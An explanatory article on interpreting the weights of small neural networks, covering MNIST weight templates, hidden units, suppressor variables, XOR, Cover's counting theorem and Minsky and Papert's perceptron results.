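# Interpreting hidden-unit weights in small neural networks

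## How a small network computes, and what its weights are

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. The multipliers are the network's weights, and a training procedure finds them from examples. In the simplest kind of network, the inputs connect straight to the outputs. Many networks have a layer of units in between, called hidden units because they are neither inputs nor outputs. A network with hidden units usually classifies patterns better than one without.

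A network with hidden units is also harder to explain. With no hidden units, each weight joins one input to one possible answer, and a person can read it as evidence for or against that answer. A hidden unit's weights join the inputs to a quantity that is learned in training and not labeled in the data. Interpreting hidden-unit weights means trying to work out what that quantity is. The problem is about as old as the popular method for training such units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, reported that hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain", and supported this by drawing the weights of a small network and saying what several of its units represented.

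### Handwritten digits and a network with no hidden layer

Much of the work on small networks uses MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. According to *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, from the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, the 60,000 training images come from 250 people, half of them US Census Bureau employees and half high school students, and the 10,000 test images come from a different 250 people. A good test score therefore means that the network can recognize digits in unfamiliar handwriting. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 (white) to 1 (black). Unrolled, an image becomes x, a list of 784 numbers.

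The University of Washington's course notes *Neural networks* point out that the makers of MNIST also centred every digit in its box. Centring matters because each weight in a plain network belongs to one fixed pixel. If a 7 moves four pixels to the left, the network applies a different set of weights to its strokes.

A single-layer network computes ten scores from the image, one per digit:

output = Wx + b

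W is a table of weights with ten rows, one for each digit, and 784 columns, one for each pixel. b is a list of ten biases. To score the digit 3, for example, the network multiplies each weight in the row for 3 by the matching pixel value, adds up the 784 products, and then adds the bias for 3. The network picks the digit with the highest score. It has 784 × 10 = 7,840 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 adjustable numbers in total.

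The textbook gives a smaller example, a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are −2 and the bias is 3, so the weighted sum plus the bias is 3 for inputs (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −1 for (1, 1). If the unit outputs 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise, it outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The weights set how much each input counts and whether it raises or lowers the sum, while the bias sets how easily the unit outputs 1. Rumelhart and colleagues treat the bias as one more weight, attached to an extra input that is always 1, so training can adjust it like any other weight.

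### Adding a hidden layer

With one hidden layer the calculation has two steps:

h = f(Wx + b)

output = Vh + c

W and b now apply to the hidden units instead of the digits. Each row of W holds one hidden unit's incoming weights. The unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, just as each digit's score was computed before. The function f then turns that sum into the unit's activation, which is one entry in the list h. V holds the outgoing weights from the hidden units to the ten outputs, and c holds the output biases.

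The textbook's main example has 30 hidden units. That gives 784 × 30 = 23,520 incoming weights, 30 hidden biases, 30 × 10 = 300 outgoing weights and 10 output biases, which makes 23,860 numbers, about three times as many as before. Nearly 99 per cent of them are incoming weights. (The textbook also puts the ten outputs through f. Its f always rises as its input rises, so the largest score stays the largest and the answer is the same.)

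The function f has to be nonlinear, so its graph can't be a straight line. UMBC's *Backpropagation demo*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, notes that otherwise the network can learn only linear models. Without f, the output is V(Wx + b) + c, which multiplies out to (VW)x + (Vb + c). This is one table of weights times x plus one list of biases, so the hidden layer adds nothing that a single-layer network couldn't compute.

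Three choices of f are common:

| Name | f(z) | Very negative z | z = 0 | Very positive z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (logistic) | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | near 0 | 0.5 | near 1 |
| Tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | near −1 | 0 | near 1 |
| ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | z, with no ceiling |

The early papers mostly use the sigmoid, a smoothed on-off switch. Gutierrez-Osuna recommends tanh in the lecture *Multi-layer perceptrons I*, arguing that networks generally train faster when f is symmetric about zero.

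The choice of f changes what it means for a unit to be "off". If the weighted sum is −5, a sigmoid unit has an activation of about 0.007 and contributes almost nothing to the outputs, while a ReLU unit contributes exactly nothing. A tanh unit has an activation very close to −1, so it pushes the outputs as hard as a fully active unit would, but in the opposite direction. Someone who looks only at the incoming weights and doesn't know f can't tell these cases apart.

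### Where the weights come from

Training starts from random weights. For one network, Rumelhart and colleagues drew them uniformly between −0.3 and 0.3. The training procedure, called gradient descent, runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The textbook's program uses ten images for each adjustment and goes through 50,000 training images 30 times, so it adjusts the weights 150,000 times.

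For hidden units there is an obvious difficulty, because the data contains no right answer for them. Backpropagation is the method for getting around it. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, puts the central point simply: a hidden unit can affect the error only through its effects on the next layer. So the procedure starts with the errors at the outputs and passes them back along the outgoing weights, and each hidden unit ends up with an error signal of its own. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, the next chapter of Neural Networks and Deep Learning, writes this signal as δ. It measures how fast the total error changes when the unit's weighted sum changes. For a weight from a pixel with value x into that unit, one example then gives:

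change in weight = −η × δ × x

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Each update to a weight is multiplied by x, the value of its pixel, so the weight doesn't change when the pixel is white and x is 0. The corner pixels of MNIST are white in almost every image, so their weights finish training close to their random starting values, unless the training procedure also shrinks weights in some other way. These weights will appear in any drawing of the unit's weights, but they aren't evidence of anything the network learned.

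In this formula, δ for a given image is the same for all 784 of a unit's incoming weights, and only x differs from pixel to pixel. So training on an image adds a faint copy of it to the unit's weights, or subtracts one, depending on the sign of δ. With plain gradient descent, a hidden unit's final incoming weights are its random starting weights plus a weighted sum of training images. It's perhaps not surprising, then, if the weights contain fragments of strokes, or if those fragments are hard to name, since the sum includes tens of thousands of digits.

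Rumelhart and colleagues start from small random weights to break the symmetry between hidden units. If two units began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive identical changes at every step and stay identical. Because the starting weights are random, chance partly determines what each unit ends up doing.

Units can also stop learning. The signal δ contains the slope of f as a factor, and a sigmoid is nearly flat when its output is close to 0 or 1. A unit whose output stays near either value gets only tiny changes to its incoming weights, even if those weights are poor.

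### Three questions about a hidden unit

Hinton describes a network's weights as holding its long-term knowledge and its activations as holding its short-term knowledge. After training, a unit's weights are the same for every image, while its activation changes from one image to the next. People easily confuse the two, and discussions of what a hidden unit "does" tend to mix up at least three questions.

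For any given image, the incoming weights, the bias and f determine how active the unit is. In principle, the image that would activate it most is black wherever the weight is positive and white wherever it is negative. People don't write digits that look like this, however. Which real digits activate the unit depends on the data as well as the weights, and those digits can look quite different from the ideal pattern.

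A unit's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights. The unit adds its activation times an outgoing weight to each of the ten scores. Two units with the same incoming weights are active on exactly the same images, but they cancel each other out if one's outgoing weights are the negatives of the other's. If a unit's ten outgoing weights all equal 3, it raises every score by the same amount, however active it is, and so never changes the network's answer. Its incoming weights would not reveal this.

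To say that a hidden unit encodes something is to claim that its activation lines up with something a person has a word for. In the best-known early example, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on the relationships in two matching family trees, one English and one Italian, with a separate input for each of the 24 people. Nothing in the inputs marked anyone's nationality or age. They concluded from a drawing of the incoming weights that one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. In Hinton's 1989 account of the same task, unit 4 encodes the branch. That may reflect a different training run or a renumbered drawing, but it shows that such labels come from a person looking at a picture.

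Everyday usage conflates what activates a unit with whether the rest of the network uses it. According to the maths teaching site Brilliant, researchers say that a unit has learned a feature if its weights and bias make it activate when the feature is present. But the unit might activate just as strongly for other things, and the rest of the network might not use it.

All three answers would agree if each hidden unit detected one part of a digit, which is probably how most people picture it. The textbook gives the example of four hidden units that each detect one part of a 0, so that when all four are active the network can conclude that the digit is a 0. Each unit would be active when its stroke is present, raise the score for 0, and encode the stroke. But the textbook offers this example "for the sake of argument" and says that nothing forces a trained network to work this way. Experiments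 are needed to show whether real hidden units come close to doing so.

Even then, the third question may not have a single answer. Hinton observes that whether a network's code counts as "local" (one unit per concept) or "distributed" (each concept spread over many units, and each unit shared by many concepts) depends on the language used to describe the task. One can always invent a vocabulary in which each unit stands for exactly one term. I take this as a warning, since an invented term explains a unit only if somebody can say what the term means.

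### Middle units that did not learn

Neural networks had units between input and output before backpropagation. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a network with sensory, association and response units. The association units were in the same position as today's hidden units, but their connections from the sensory units (W in the notation above) did not change with experience. Learning instead changed each association unit's "value", the strength of the signal it passed on to the responses (V).

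Rumelhart and colleagues say that the "feature analysers" in perceptrons are not true hidden units because their input connections are "fixed by hand". "By hand" is a little misleading for Rosenblatt's own design, where most of this wiring was random. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), which covers the machine that Rosenblatt's laboratory built, also calls the connections "effectively random" and says that the values stored in the association units form the machine's memory. But Rumelhart and colleagues are right that the middle units did not learn their features. Where the wiring is random, the incoming weights contain no information about the task, and whatever the machine has learned is on the outgoing side.

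The middle units were fixed in the standard perceptron, but not in every system Rosenblatt studied. *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962) has a chapter on systems with variable connections from sensory to association units, including a section on "back-propagating error correction procedures".

For historical reasons, the terms for counting layers are inconsistent. Rosenblatt's perceptron has three layers of units but only one layer of adjustable weights. Neural Networks and Deep Learning also counts layers of units, so it calls its network with 30 hidden units "three-layer". Gutierrez-Osuna counts layers of weights and calls the same kind of network "two-layer", while some papers of the 1980s use "two-layered" for a network with no hidden units. Counting hidden layers avoids the confusion. A single-layer network has none, and a multilayer network, or multilayer perceptron, has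 at least one.

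## Reading the weights of a network with no hidden layer

In a single-layer network, each weight connects a pixel to a particular digit, so the purpose of each weighted sum is known. People still misread these weights, and they make the same mistakes with hidden units because those also start with a weighted sum of the pixels.

### What each pixel contributes

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, use a toy image with four pixels and three possible answers. The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2, on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying each value by its weight gives the amount that each pixel adds to each score:

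| | Pixel 1 (56) | Pixel 2 (231) | Pixel 3 (24) | Pixel 4 (2) | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.2 | −115.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 84.0 | 300.3 | 50.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| Ship | 0 | 57.75 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The slides print 61.95 for the ship, which leaves out the bias.)

The network outputs "dog", and the table fully explains why. Dog leads cat by 534.7 points, 415.8 of which come from pixel 2. How much a weight matters for a particular image also depends on the pixel's value. Cat's largest weight is 2.0, on pixel 4, but that pixel's value is only 2 here, so it adds only 4.0.

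An MNIST image has 784 products per digit instead of four, but each digit's score is still exactly the sum of its products and its bias. With a hidden layer, the score is no longer a sum of separate contributions from each pixel, because the nonlinear function f makes the effect of one pixel depend on the values of the others.

### Weights drawn as templates

Reading 784 products is tedious, so people usually draw the weights instead. *Looking inside neural nets*, a chapter of ml4a's online teaching guide, makes a weight image for each digit by placing each weight at the position of its pixel, with the lowest weight in black and the highest in white. The image for 0 looks like a blurry 0 with a dark centre. Its high weights lie where 0s tend to have ink, and its low weights lie in the hole, where 0s are blank and other digits have ink. All ten images look like blurry digits, and ml4a calls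 them templates.

The training rule explains the resemblance. A single-layer network usually turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression*, a set of course notes, derives the resulting gradient. For one training image x, the weights for digit k change like this:

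change in weights for k = η × (y_k − p_k) × x

Here η is the learning rate, p_k is the probability that the network gives to digit k, and y_k is 1 if the image is a k and 0 otherwise. The term in brackets is positive for images of k and negative for all other images. Training therefore builds the template for 3 out of images, as it does with a hidden unit's weights, but here it always adds images of 3s and subtracts images of all other digits.

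The template is therefore a contrast between 3s and everything else, even if it looks like an average 3, and ink that 3s share with 8s partly cancels out. Some images also change the weights much more than others. If the network already gives a neat 3 a probability of 0.99, that image changes the weights by a hundredth of its pixel values (times η), while a scrawled 3 with a probability of 0.2 changes them by eighty times as much.

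The resemblance is much weaker when the images in a class vary more. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ml4a reports an accuracy of 37 per cent on it, against about 90 per cent on MNIST, and the templates are mostly blobs of colour. Those for airplanes and ships have blue edges from the sky and the water. Each class has only one template, and Johnson (2022), in lecture slides at the University of Michigan, points out that the one for horses has two heads, presumably because some of the horses face left and others face right.

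The weight images for digits are easy to mistake for pictures of typical digits because they roughly resemble them. The mistake is less likely when the weights for a horse class show a horse with two heads.

### Adding the same picture to every template

Suppose someone draws a house on a 28 by 28 grid and adds it to all ten templates. For any given image, all ten scores then change by the same amount, namely the house's values times the pixels. The ranking of the digits stays the same. So do the probabilities, because the extra factor appears above and below the line and cancels:

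e^((w_k + a)·x) / Σ_j e^((w_j + a)·x) = e^(w_k·x) / Σ_j e^(w_j·x)

where w_k is the list of weights for digit k, a is the house, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The network is exactly as good as before, and every one of its templates now has a house in it.

The University of Edinburgh notes make this point for two classes, and mention that one could fix one class's weights at zero and fit the rest. For MNIST, one could do this by subtracting the template for 0 from all ten templates. The picture for 0 would then be blank, but the network would recognize 0s just as well.

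So a single weight alone isn't evidence for or against a class. In the Stanford example, the weight from pixel 3 to cat is 0.1, so a brighter pixel 3 raises the cat score. But the weights from pixel 3 to ship and dog are 0.2 and 2.1, so their scores rise faster and cat becomes less probable.

The differences between templates are meaningful. The template for 3 minus the template for 5 shows which pixels the network uses to tell a 3 from a 5, and adding the same image to every template does not change this difference. Subtracting the average of all ten templates from each one also removes any image added to all of them.

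In practice the problem is milder than the algebra allows. The ten values of y_k add up to 1, and so do the ten probabilities, so the ten brackets in the training rule add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the total of the ten weights on a pixel, and if these weights started small and random, whatever the templates have in common remains faint noise. Training methods that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, don't preserve this total. Regularisation, which changes training to favour some weights over others, can remove the ambiguity. A penalty on the squares of the weights, for instance, favours the version in which the ten weights on each pixel add up to zero. Test accuracy still wouldn't reveal a house shared by all ten templates. Networks with hidden units have this ambiguity and several others.

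### The border of the picture

The edges of an MNIST weight image are often speckled. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the dataset's web page, its makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then placed the digit's centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 image. This leaves a margin that few digits reach. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) counts 65 pixels, about 8 per cent, that are zero in all 70,000 images. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, call such pixels "dead" and note that others change in only a few images.

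As with hidden units, the weights on dead pixels never change during training, so the speckles are their random starting values. Retraining the network from a new random start would produce different speckles, so comparing the two pictures is an easy way to find which parts to ignore.

This can confuse people, as in the thread *Zero gradient in firt layer* on the forum for PyTorch, a software library for training networks. The gradient for the first layer of an MNIST network appeared to be all zeros because the printout showed only the first and last few columns, which belong to pixels in the corners of the image. Someone who replied plotted one unit's gradient as a 28 by 28 image and attributed the zeros to the blank borders.

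Whether the border is random depends on how the weights are initialised and whether the pixels are rescaled, and a weight image shows neither. A single-layer network can start with all its weights at zero, because each output has its own labels and there is no symmetry to break. Its border then stays blank. Many programs also rescale the pixels first. *Sign Lock-In* (2026), a paper on compressing networks, uses what it calls the usual normalisation for MNIST, which subtracts 0.1307 from each pixel and divides by 0.3081. A dead pixel then enters the network as about −0.42 instead of 0, so its weight does change in training. The weights of all the dead pixels change in step with the bias, by −0.42 times as much under plain gradient descent, which adds an even tint to the border on top of the speckles. The tint acts as an extra bias and is unrelated to the shape of the digit.

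### Weights that cancel noise

Dead pixels are at least easy to find. It is harder to notice a pixel that varies from image to image, has a large weight that really improves the accuracy, and contains no information about the class by itself. The standard account of this comes from brain research, where people had been drawing classifier weights as maps of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, start with two measurements:

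x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The noise might be a heartbeat that both sensors pick up. With weights of 1 and −1, the sum is x1 − x2, which is exactly the signal. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the classifier computes 6 − 5 = 1. If the signal is 0, it computes 5 − 5 = 0. The classifier is never wrong, and its two weights are equally large, although the second sensor measures only the noise. Listing each input's exact contribution doesn't help here. When the signal is 1, the contributions are 6 and −5, but it would be a mistake to read the −5 as evidence against the signal.

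In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative measurement gets the larger weight. The averages of the two classes differ by 3 in x1 and are equal in x2. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in x1 and 0.15 in x2, and the two tend to move in opposite directions, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. The sum x1 + 2·x2 still separates the class averages by 3, but its noise has a variance of 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, compared with 1.02 for x1 alone. In their simulated data, the correlation with the class is 0.83 for x1, 0.04 for x2, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

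A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, while a filter describes how to combine the measurements to recover the signal. A classifier's weights are a filter. The same weights have to amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so a weight alone doesn't show which it is doing. Even its sign doesn't show whether the measurement goes up or down with the signal.

For a linear classifier with one output, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern can be recovered by a simple formula:

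pattern ∝ covariance of the inputs × weights

The covariance is a table of how much each pair of inputs varies together. In the two-sensor example, if the signal and noise are independent with variances S and N, the rows of the table are (S + N, N) and (N, N). Multiplying by the weights (1, −1) gives (S, 0), which correctly shows that only the first sensor contains the signal. If the inputs were all uncorrelated, the formula would multiply each weight by the variance of its own input, and a large weight on an uninformative input couldn't occur. But the pixels of a handwritten digit are strongly correlated, since one pen stroke covers several neighbours.

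An input like x2 is known as a suppressor variable. *Feature salience* (2026) gives an example with photographs that have a watermark unrelated to the class. The watermark disturbs the pixels under it, so a model may subtract pixels that contain only the watermark from watermarked pixels that are informative. More elaborate tools don't automatically avoid the problem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs reduce to the weights when the model is linear, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the concern to nonlinear models.

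Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, question how often this matters with real data, objecting that the original examples are special cases with a weak signal. They added an artificial signal to some of the recordings from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain, so they knew where the signal was. Electrodes without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the largest weights, and the errors disappeared when the signal was strong. This is somewhat reassuring, but the example with weights of 1 and 2 doesn't have a weak signal, since x1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class. The problem only requires noise that is correlated in an awkward way. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also admit that it isn't straightforward to tell which situation a real dataset is in.

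The opposite mistake is to treat a small weight as a sign that the pixel is uninformative. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a few brain regions. The disease may also affect other regions that the classifier didn't need. MNIST has the same redundancy. Zhao and colleagues kept 100 of the 784 pixels and got 91.2 per cent accuracy from a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, against 95.7 per cent with all the pixels. Many of the 684 discarded pixels are surely informative about the digit.

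The weights still correctly describe what the classifier computes. It subtracts x2, so its answers would change if the second sensor broke. The pattern instead describes where the signal is. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that looking at inputs one at a time misses information that exists only in their combination. In this example, x2 is very informative once x1 is known.

### Two networks with the same accuracy and different pictures

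Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, trained two single-layer networks on MNIST that differ in how they turn weights into probabilities. The ordinary one used softmax on the scores. The other used the distance d_k between the image and the weights for digit k, treating both as points in a space with 784 dimensions:

p_k = (1 / d_k^n) / Σ_j (1 / d_j^n)

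where n is a constant chosen in advance. In both cases the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is −log p for the correct digit.

With softmax, a probability of 1 would need an infinite score, so the weights can go on growing. With distances, the probability reaches 1 when d_k is 0, which happens when the weights are identical to the image. If there were one training image per digit, the best weights would be a copy of it. For thousands of images, differentiating the loss gives

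change in weights for k = η × n × (y_k − p_k) × (x − w_k) / d_k²

The bracket with y_k and p_k is the same as before, but x has become x − w_k. An image of a 3 now moves the weights for 3 towards itself, whereas softmax would add another copy of the image to them. The weights settle when these updates cancel out. They are then a weighted average of the training images, in which the 3s count positively and the other digits negatively, so a pixel that is zero in every image has a weight of zero.

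The pictures fit this account. The harmonic network's weights look like the digits, and most of those near the edge are almost exactly zero, while the ordinary network's weights there are not close to zero. Baek and colleagues trained each network for 10 passes through the data, in batches of 64 images. The ordinary network's test accuracy was 92.50 per cent and the harmonic network's was 92.49 per cent, a difference of one image in 10,000.

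Baek and colleagues present the ordinary network's pictures as an example of uninterpretable weights, whereas ml4a describes ten blurry digits in pictures from the same kind of network. Differences in the starting weights, the length of training and the colour scale could probably explain the disagreement, which also shows how much the judgement depends on the viewer.

Any classification the harmonic network makes could also be made by an ordinary single-layer network with biases. The squared distance is |x|² − 2 w_k·x + |w_k|², and |x|² is the same for every digit. The nearest digit is therefore the one with the highest value of w_k·x − |w_k|²/2, which is an ordinary single-layer score with a bias of −|w_k|²/2. Baek and colleagues show a toy problem that their harmonic network solves and their ordinary layer doesn't, with one point at (0, 0) and four others around it, each in its own class.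 But they define the ordinary layer without biases, so it gives every class a score of zero at (0, 0). With biases, it could solve the problem too.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two networks compute the same thing, since they may get different digits wrong. But it does mean that the clarity of a network's we ​​​​​​ights is no sign of how well it classifies. The clarity comes from the harmonic loss, which rewards weights for being close to images of the digit, while softmax rewards them only for telling digits apart. The harmonic network's answers don't depend on clear pictures either. If you rewrite it as an ordinary network with the biases given above, you can add the house to all ten templates without changing its answer on any image.

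## What a hidden layer makes possible

A single-layer network can draw only flat boundaries. It prefers 3 to 5 when the score for 3 is higher, so the boundary between the two answers lies where

(w_3 − w_5)·x + (b_3 − b_5) = 0

With two pixels, this equation describes a straight line. With three it describes a plane, and with 784 a flat surface called a hyperplane. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can separate every point in one class from every point in the other. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) defines two classes as linearly separable if there is a list of weights w and a number t such that w·x is above t for every point x in one class and below t for every point x in the other. If no such weights exist, a single-layer network will get some of the points wrong, however long it trains.

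### A problem with four points and no solution

The standard example is exclusive-or, or XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a single-layer network could do this by outputting 1 whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive. Each of the four possible inputs then puts a condition on the weights:

| x1 | x2 | Correct output | Condition |
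|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Adding the first and the last gives w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. Having two outputs and picking the higher score doesn't help, because the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

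Plotted on a plane, the four inputs are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two opposite corners. No straight line can separate the classes, because the diagonals cross at the centre, and the centre would have to be on both sides of the line.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, attribute the failure to the way networks without hidden units treat similar inputs. These networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but in XOR the inputs that overlap least, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), need the same output. They also point out that such a network could solve XOR if the data included a third input that was 1 when the first two were both 1 and 0 otherwise. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a bias of −0.5 would then work. A hidden unit can compute such a feature from the original two inputs, so the data need not include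 it.

### Two hidden units that solve it

Take two hidden units that each output 1 if their weighted sum plus bias is positive and 0 otherwise. Both have incoming weights of 1 and 1. The first has a bias of −0.5, so it is on when at least one input is 1 (OR). The second has a bias of −1.5, so it is on only when both are (AND). The output unit has weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 (OR) | h2 (AND) | h1 − h2 − 0.5 | Output |
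|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the four corners of the square to three points. (0, 0) and (1, 1) stay where they are, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) both land on (1, 0). The line h1 − h2 = 0.5 then separates (1, 0) from the other two points. The output unit's boundary is still a straight line, but in the space of hidden activations instead of inputs.

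Because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations, they also produce the same output, whatever the outgoing weights are. A network with this hidden layer therefore can't output the value of x1, which differs between the two inputs.

The two hidden units have identical incoming weights, so drawings of those weights would be identical too, although one unit computes OR and the other AND. The entire difference is in the biases, which a weight image leaves out. These units are also about as simple as hidden units get. (Other weights solve XOR as well, including some with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output.)

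### How many labellings a flat boundary can produce

XOR is nearly a special case when there are only four points. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to label the corners of a square with 0s and 1s, and a straight line can produce 14 of them, all except XOR and its negation, which swaps the 0s and 1s.

Cover's function counting theorem, published in 1965, gives the number for any set of N points in general position:

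C(N, d) = 2 × Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

Here d is the number of adjustable numbers in the unit, so two inputs and a bias make d = 3. Points are in general position if any d of them are linearly independent when the bias is written as an extra input that is always 1. In the plane, this means that no three points lie on one line, which is true of the corners of a square. For those four corners, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

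The proof adds the points one at a time. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out in a page. Take any labelling of the existing points that a flat boundary can produce. If one of the boundaries that produce it passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of the first kind, and

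C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

For the square, a line can produce all 8 labellings of the first three corners. For 6 of these, the line can pass through the fourth corner, so each of those counts twice, and the total is 8 + 6 = 14. Cover lists several people who had already used this argument to count separable labellings, and traces the proof to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

With more inputs, the separable labellings soon become rare. A flat boundary can produce 104 of the 256 labellings of a cube's corners, which represent three binary inputs. (The formula would give 128, but the four corners of each face lie in one plane, so they aren't in general position.) With four inputs, it can produce 1,882 of 65,536 labellings, and with five, 94,572 of about 4.3 billion, or about one in 45,000.

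When N is 2d, the sum covers half of the binomial coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable. Cover therefore puts a unit's capacity at two patterns per adjustable weight. A unit with 784 pixel weights and a bias has an even chance of separating 1,570 images if they are in general position and labelled by coin flips. For 60,000 such images, the chance is less than one in 10^16,000.

Despite that number, single-layer networks get about 92 per cent of MNIST right. The theorem counts all labellings equally, and nearly all of them are random noise. Reed and Marks (1999) note in *Neural Smithing* that two well-separated clusters remain linearly separable no matter how many points they contain. The count therefore shows that flat boundaries are a very restricted family, but only measurements can show how much the restriction hurts performance on digits.

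Reed and Marks also warn that with fewer than about 2d points, a flat boundary will probably separate the classes even if the labels are meaningless. Someone who finds that a 785-number unit perfectly separates its 500 training images has therefore learned very little about the images.

The theorem also helps to explain the third input in the XOR example. This input raises d to 4 and lifts the point (1, 1) out of the plane of the others. Since C(4, 4) is 16, a flat boundary can then produce every labelling. The hidden layer with OR and AND instead leaves three distinct points, which have 8 labellings, all of them separable. That is fewer than the 14 available with no hidden layer, so a hidden layer with fixed weights can make a network less capable. The gain comes from being able to choose the hidden weights to suit the task.

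No equally simple formula exists for networks with adjustable hidden units. Even with two hidden units, the count can depend on the points' positions as well as their number. In *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*, Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) call Cover's theorem a milestone that has proved hard to extend.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) analyzes a perceptron that, like Rosenblatt's, has a fixed middle layer. Here, that layer is a set of yes-or-no tests on an image, and the perceptron adds up their results using adjustable weights. It can easily compute XOR if one test uses both inputs. The theorems therefore concern what the weighted sum can compute when each test can use only a limited amount of the image. These results are both broader and more limited than the claim that neural networks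 can't compute XOR, which people often remember the book for proving.

One theorem is about whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Suppose each test covers only a small region of fixed diameter. Minsky and Papert use four figures, much longer than that diameter, which differ only at their left and right ends. The first figure is disconnected. Changing either end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it disconnected.

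No test covers both ends, so changing the left end adds the same amount L to the total whatever the right end looks like, and changing the right end likewise adds a fixed amount R. The total has to be negative for the first figure and positive after either change, so L and R are both positive. But then the total is also positive after both changes, and the perceptron wrongly accepts a disconnected figure. This is the same proof as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

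A second theorem limits the number of pixels each test can use instead of the distance between them. The order of a problem is the smallest k such that a perceptron can solve it with tests that each use at most k pixels. Parity, or whether the number of black pixels is odd, is XOR extended to n inputs. According to the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the most important result in the book is that parity has order n, so at least one test has to use every pixel.

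An earlier paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967), gives the proof. Any test on k pixels is a weighted sum of simpler tests of the form "all of these pixels are black", with at most k pixels each. Parity doesn't depend on which pixels are black, so one can average the weights over every reordering of the pixels, which gives all tests of the same size the same weight. If m pixels are black, then (m choose j) tests of size j are on, and this number is a polynomial of degree j in m. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It has to be positive when m is odd and not positive when m is even, so it switches n times between m = 0 and m = n. Its degree, and therefore k, must be at least n.

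Hidden units can still take input from the whole image, and the same 1967 paper shows that such units can compute parity. Every unit has a weight of 1 on every pixel, so all their weight images would be the same blank square. The first unit is on if more than 0 pixels are black, the second if more than 1 are, and so on. The outgoing weights alternate between 1 and −1, so the contributions of the active units cancel in pairs, leaving 1 if the number of black pixels is odd and 0 if it is even. This takes n hidden units for n pixels, and for two inputs it is exactly the OR and AND solution.

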